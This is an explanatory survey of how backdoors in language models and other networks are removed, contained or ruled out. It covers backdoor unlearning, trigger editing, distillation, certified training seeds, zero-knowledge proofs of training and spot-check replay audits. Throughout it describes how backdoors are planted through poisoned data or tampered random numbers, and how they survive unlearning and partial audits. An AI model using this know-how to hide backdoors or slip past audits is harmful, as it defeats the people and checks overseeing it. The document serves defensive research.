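A defender who knows a trigger can train the model to ignore it by inserting the trigger into ordinary text and keeping the text's normal continuation. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether this also removes backdoors that the defender doesn't know about. They used six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and up to eight backdoors each, and removed one backdoor at a time.

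In Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to ignore a trigger that switched its output to German also suppressed one that switched it to French. Removing backdoors that changed the text to capitals or lower case suppressed the French one too, but a control run on clean text did not. The benefit seems to depend on how similar the required changes are inside the model. Removing other kinds of backdoor barely affected those that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

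Bouger and colleagues suggest that developers could plant their own backdoors and then remove them, in the hope of also removing an attacker's. Their results make this plausible for some poisoned models. But all the triggers they planted themselves were phrases of three unusual words, installed in the same way, so an attacker's backdoor may be less similar to the defender's. A signature check written directly into the weights might have nothing in common with the defender's backdoors.

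Even when the defender knows the trigger, unlearning may only change the trigger's effect. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) reports that a common method, which trains the model away from the attacker's chosen answer, often leaves the trigger causing a different wrong answer. The attack success rate then falls, although the trigger still controls the model. The paper's remedy is to train the model to treat paired texts alike when they differ only in the trigger.

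### How much change is enough?

Khilar's experiments show how much a defender's knowledge matters. A defender who knew that the backdoor made the models agree with users' mistakes, but not what triggered it, could subtract a general tendency to agree from the weights. Subtracting it at full strength cut the attack success rate from 100% to 3%, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 87% to 67%. At half strength, accuracy was 82%, but the attack still worked 55% of the time.

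Once the weight scan had found a trigger word, Khilar could make a much narrower edit that stopped the early layers from responding to it. The attack success rate fell to 14% on average, and 14 of the 17 models passed tests of both removal and ordinary performance. In one failure, the scan had picked "capital", a word the model needed to answer its questions about capital cities. Deleting the suspected word from every prompt worked at least as well as editing the weights. Across six other models, deletion left an average attack success rate of 5% and accuracy of 88%, compared with 10% and 86% for the edit.

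None of these shortcuts suits a signature-based backdoor, because its triggers may have no word in common and its bad output may be unknown. But the bank could train a new network from random weights on the suspect network's outputs for ordinary inputs, as in Christiano and colleagues' defence. Those inputs almost never contain a valid signature, so the new network learns nothing about the backdoor.

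This replaces every weight, so the bank keeps only what the new network learns from the old one's answers. The bank avoids the cost of labelling examples but must pay for a training run, which few buyers of a large language model could afford. Copying also preserves any bad behaviour that appears on ordinary inputs, including a whitelist if the favoured people's records are among those inputs. For changes larger than the small edits that need a known trigger but short of complete replacement, no theorem establishes how much is enough to remove a backdoor from a large trained model while keeping the model useful.

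### Limiting what the model can do

The owner can also leave the model unchanged and limit the damage that a backdoor could cause. Matsuoka points out that a model running on a computer with no network access can't send data to an attacker, even if its weights contain instructions to do so. An agent without permission to delete protected files can't delete them either. Software separate from the model has to enforce these limits. The agent also mustn't be able to alter the backups, or a triggered backdoor could destroy them along with the original data.

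These restrictions work whether the trigger is a common word or a digital signature, but only when the model doesn't need the harmful action for its job. The bank bought its classifier to approve loans, so it can't block approvals. It could cap the amount the classifier may approve without a human check, which would limit the loss from each rigged application but not the number of rigged applications.

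## Can a developer prove that no backdoor was planted?

If a bank can't tell whether a finished model contains a backdoor, it could instead ask for evidence that the developer never had the chance to plant one. Cryptographers answered Simmons this way in the 1980s. The warden can't tell whether a finished signature hides a message, so he takes part in making it.

### Signing with the warden's help

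Desmedt (1988), in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, designed a scheme in which the signer and the warden choose the random number together. It relies on a technique called commitment. The signer picks a number and sends it to the warden in encrypted form. Later the signer reveals the number and the encryption key, and the warden checks them against the encrypted version. This prevents the warden from reading the number early and the signer from changing it after sending it.

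For each letter, the signer commits to a number and the warden replies with a random number. The signer multiplies the two, uses the product to sign, and opens the commitment so that the warden can check it. The signer had to choose before seeing the warden's number, so the product is random and can't carry a message. Before the first letter, the signer also gives a zero-knowledge proof that the public key is the product of two primes of the right kind. This convinces the warden that the claim is true without revealing anything else, including the primes.

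ElGamal's scheme would need a small change, because a warden who knew the whole nonce could work out the signing key. In the worked example, the signer could pick 9 and send the warden $5^9=11$. With a large prime, this would fix the signer's choice without revealing it. Suppose the warden picks 16. The nonce is then $9+16=25$, which leaves 3 on division by 22, and the warden can calculate the first number of the signature himself:

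$$11\times5^{16}=11\times3=33=10 \pmod{23}.$$

The signer sends $(10,5)$, the same signature that hid the message 3 before. This time the 3 is there by chance. To send it deliberately, the signer would have had to guess the warden's 16 in advance, and with the nonce fixed, only one signature on the letter passes the check. The warden can trust this signature only because he helped to make it.

### The bit that remains

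The signer can still send one bit by deliberately giving a wrong answer. The warden then stops the protocol, no letter arrives, and the friend can take the silence as a "yes". Desmedt argues that this bit isn't subliminal, because the warden sees the failure and can arrest the signer for it. The friend also can't fully rely on the bit, since an outsider who tried to forge a letter would cause the same kind of failure.

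A warden who tolerates repeated failed attempts would let through more than one bit. The signer learns the final nonce before the letter goes out, and could abandon every attempt until the nonce contains the wanted bits, as in the narrowband channel in ElGamal's scheme. The warden should therefore count every failure, whatever reason the signer gives.

### Random numbers for training

A proof that the developer ran the right training program doesn't rule out a backdoor if the developer also supplies the random numbers. Planting the white-box backdoors described by Goldwasser and colleagues, or the statistically undetectable one described by Bogdanov and colleagues, requires tampering only with those numbers, so a proof covering every later step would be valid even with the backdoor present.

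Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to secure the random numbers. The simplest is for the bank to supply them. It could supply a short seed, which the training program expands into all the numbers it needs. The bank can then expand the seed itself and check that the starting weights match. If training never changes the first layer, as in Bogdanov and colleagues' networks, the bank can also check that layer in the finished file. But this convinces only the bank, because another company that later gets the model would have to trust that the bank and the developer hadn't chosen the seed together.

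Several servers could instead generate the numbers jointly, using Manuel Blum's 1981 method for flipping a coin between people who don't trust each other. Each server commits to a number, then they all open their commitments and add up the numbers. The total is random if at least one server chose its number at random. The last server to open its commitment can work out the total beforehand and refuse to open it, so the protocol needs a rule for refusals, just as the warden does.

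The remaining option is for the developer to prove that it sampled the numbers properly. An auditor can't tell this from the numbers alone, just as someone who sees the 3 used in $(10,5)$ can't tell whether the signer chose it, so the developer has to show where the numbers came from.

### The seeds of the NIST curves

A long dispute about elliptic curves shows how knowing a number's origin can help settle whether it hides a backdoor. In 2000 NIST published a set of curves for digital signatures. Each came from a 20-byte seed, which the designers hashed to set one of the curve's parameters. The hashing meant nobody could pick a weak curve first and work back to a seed. But the NSA had supplied the seeds without explanation, and it could have tried many until one produced a curve with a secret weakness. Cook (2026), in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, cites the NSA's role in Dual_EC_DRBG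 as a reason for the suspicion.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from drand48, an ordinary random number generator that somebody had initialized from the computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, confirmed this by writing a separate version of the program. Before that, the usual story was that Jerry Solinas of the NSA had hashed a joke, something like "Give Bob and Jerry a raise", and forgotten the wording.

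The match can't be a coincidence. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and each published seed appeared within 10,000 tries of a starting point. That makes fewer than $10^{12}$ candidates, while a 20-byte number has about $10^{48}$ possible values.

The discovery also limits what the NSA could have done. Valsorda generously allows it any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable curves after each start, which gives

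$$63{,}000{,}000\times16\approx10^9\approx2^{30}$$

choices. Daniel Bernstein and Tanja Lange had described a way to exploit $2^{70}$ choices to reach a hypothetical class of weak curves. If finding a weak curve took about $2^{70}$ tries, $2^{30}$ tries would succeed about one time in a trillion.

The procedure produces about twice as many suitable seeds as NIST published, and the difference remains unexplained. P-256 came from the 1,842nd seed after a start on 16 August 1997, although the 876th also passed every known test. Valsorda suggests a bug as one possible reason, and the allowance of 16 curves per start leaves room for such gaps.

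The seeds had been public for 26 years, and practitioners had no serious concerns about the curves. The new evidence was about how the seeds were generated, and it survived largely by luck. If the NSA had used a better generator and kept no record of the starting value, nobody could have traced the seeds, even if the agency had been honest.

A training seed can raise the same doubt, because a developer who announces a seed of ten arbitrary digits may have tried a billion others first. But a billion tries wouldn't be enough to plant the backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' cosine network by luck. If a chosen key works only when all 1,000 hidden units fall within 0.1 of the midpoint between two whole numbers, a random draw of the weights meets that condition with probability $0.2^{1000}$, or about $10^{-699}$. The developer needs to set the weights directly, and generating them from a seed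 with a sound random number generator prevents that.

### Proving the rest of the training

The bank also needs to know that the developer followed the agreed program after the random start. A zero-knowledge proof could show this without revealing the data or the weights, but producing one takes far more computation than the training itself. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is long, often random, and carries its state from one step to the next.

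*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares the proving times of earlier systems. Kaizen, from 2024, needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving 80,000 steps would take more than two years. But proving time depends heavily on the network and the method. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per step for an eight-layer network of about the same size. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every training step of a large language model with current techniques.

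Fine-tuning is a smaller job than pretraining. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the steps of LoRA fine-tuning were carried out correctly, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. The proof takes the base model as given, so it can't rule out a backdoor that was already in it.

Liang and colleagues prove something much narrower. The developer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses some text, so the developer can't tune the model to the test or swap in a better one. The developer then proves how well the model scored on that text. Adding up benchmarks of the main operations, Liang and colleagues estimate that the proof would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. But a model with a key-triggered backdoor would still pass, because the test covers only inputs that the auditor chose.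 Liang and colleagues warn against treating such a proof as a general guarantee of safety or provenance.

### Repeating the training

An auditor who is allowed to see the data and the weights can repeat the training instead. Normally the results wouldn't match exactly, because different chips add up long lists of numbers in different orders, and rounding after every addition makes the last digits depend on the order.

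In *Open-1B*, Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 1.61 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, fixing the order of every sum and of all the training data. Auditors can repeat any of the 80,957 training steps on ordinary hardware and get the same result to the last bit. All the random numbers come from the seed 42, which is so popular with programmers that choosing it leaves little room for suspicion. When machines failed, the team resumed from a saved copy and checked that the repeated steps gave the same results, so a breakdown gives a developer no excuse to ask for a new seed.

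The run took 29.5 days on 48 Nvidia H100 chips, at about a fifth of the speed of optimised software. Partly because training took so much computing time, the team used only a tenth as much text as was used for OLMo 2 1B, a comparable open model. Open-1B averaged 50.1 on a standard set of tests, compared with 61.5 for OLMo.

Repeating the whole run at the same rate would take a single H100 more than three and a half years, so Donaghy and colleagues want many auditors to check a few steps each. Until they have covered every step, there are gaps. If a developer altered $k$ of $N$ steps and auditors check $s$ different steps at random, the chance that they check at least one altered step is

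$$1-\binom{N-k}{s}\Big/\binom{N}{s}.$$

After 1,000 checks of Open-1B, a single altered training step would still have had an almost 99% chance of going undetected. One step usually covers 1,152 stretches of text, so it could include all 250 of Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents, although they might work less well when concentrated in one step.

*ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) uses spot checks for outsourced fine-tuning. The developer regularly saves the full training state and seals a record of the whole run. The auditor chooses which steps to repeat only after the record is sealed. Each check starts from the last copy saved before the chosen step, so it also covers any steps in between. In a run of 200 steps, with five altered and a copy saved every five steps, this extra coverage raises the chance that ten checks include an altered step from 23% to 55%.

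In tests on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, all 2,100 repeated steps matched exactly, though the auditor needed the same type of chip and software as the developer. The arrangement slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%. In one run of 100 steps, Xia and colleagues falsified two of the reported figures and skipped one update. The auditor checked ten steps at random, found one of the false figures, and rejected the run.

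Xia and colleagues also tried focusing the checks on steps with unusual reported figures. For the same chance of selecting an altered step, this cut the auditor's time by 49% and 67% in two tests where the developer had changed the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. When the developer had skipped updates, the auditor needed 38% more time because the skipped steps didn't look unusual. To set the number of checks, Xia and colleagues had to know which steps were altered, and a real auditor wouldn't know this.

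The paper lists seven kinds of attack and simulates all but one, manipulation of the random numbers. The saved state includes the state of the random number generator, so repeating a step confirms that the developer used the generator correctly from that point on. The auditor must check separately that the generator started from a fair seed.

### What honest training can still contain

Desmedt's signer still chose the public key and could hide a little information in it. Desmedt considered this a minor problem because the key stays the same from one letter to the next. A developer also chooses the data and training method only once, but these choices matter much more because a backdoor needs only one model.

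If the declared data are poisoned, honest training on them will install the backdoor. Xia and colleagues exclude this case from their method. Donaghy and colleagues say their audit doesn't remove biases, but it does let an auditor know exactly which data the model learned from. Others can then search the data, but Open-1B's collection has 332 million documents, and some poisoned examples look harmless, such as Clarke and colleagues' lists of numbers.

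Certified training would still deny an attacker the strongest known ways to protect a backdoor. If the bank controls the seed and the training program is standard, the developer can influence the weights only through the training data. Nobody is known to have installed a cryptographically protected backdoor that way, so the developer would probably be limited to an ordinary poisoned backdoor, the kind that auditors have often detected in experiments.

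The training method is harder to certify. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that their remedies suit a customer who already knows which program to run and only needs someone else's computers. Many customers also pay for the developer's expertise in designing the network. A dishonest developer could include a signature checker in the declared design, and a valid proof would then confirm that the developer had trained exactly that network. The bank would have to read the program and ask the developer to justify each part. This should be easier than interpreting the weights, because a training program is far shorter and programmers write it to be read.

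### Proving who trained a model

A backdoor key can also have an honest use. Bogdanov and colleagues suggest that a developer could plant one to prove later who trained the model. Anyone can check the claim by running the model on the key and on a list of zeros, and the two outputs should be almost the same.

If the developer shows the key, anyone who sees it could present it as their own. The developer can instead give a zero-knowledge proof of knowing a key, as often as necessary. Such proofs are often slow, but Bogdanov and colleagues expect this one to be practical because the check involves only two runs of the model.

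The key depends on the first layer, so it identifies whoever generated that layer. If someone copied the layer and trained new later layers that met the theorem's conditions, the original developer's key would also work on the new model. A strong key also requires a larger network than the one in the clothing demonstration.

This proof of ownership conflicts with certified randomness, because the developer can't plant a key without controlling the first layer's random numbers, which the bank would supply instead.
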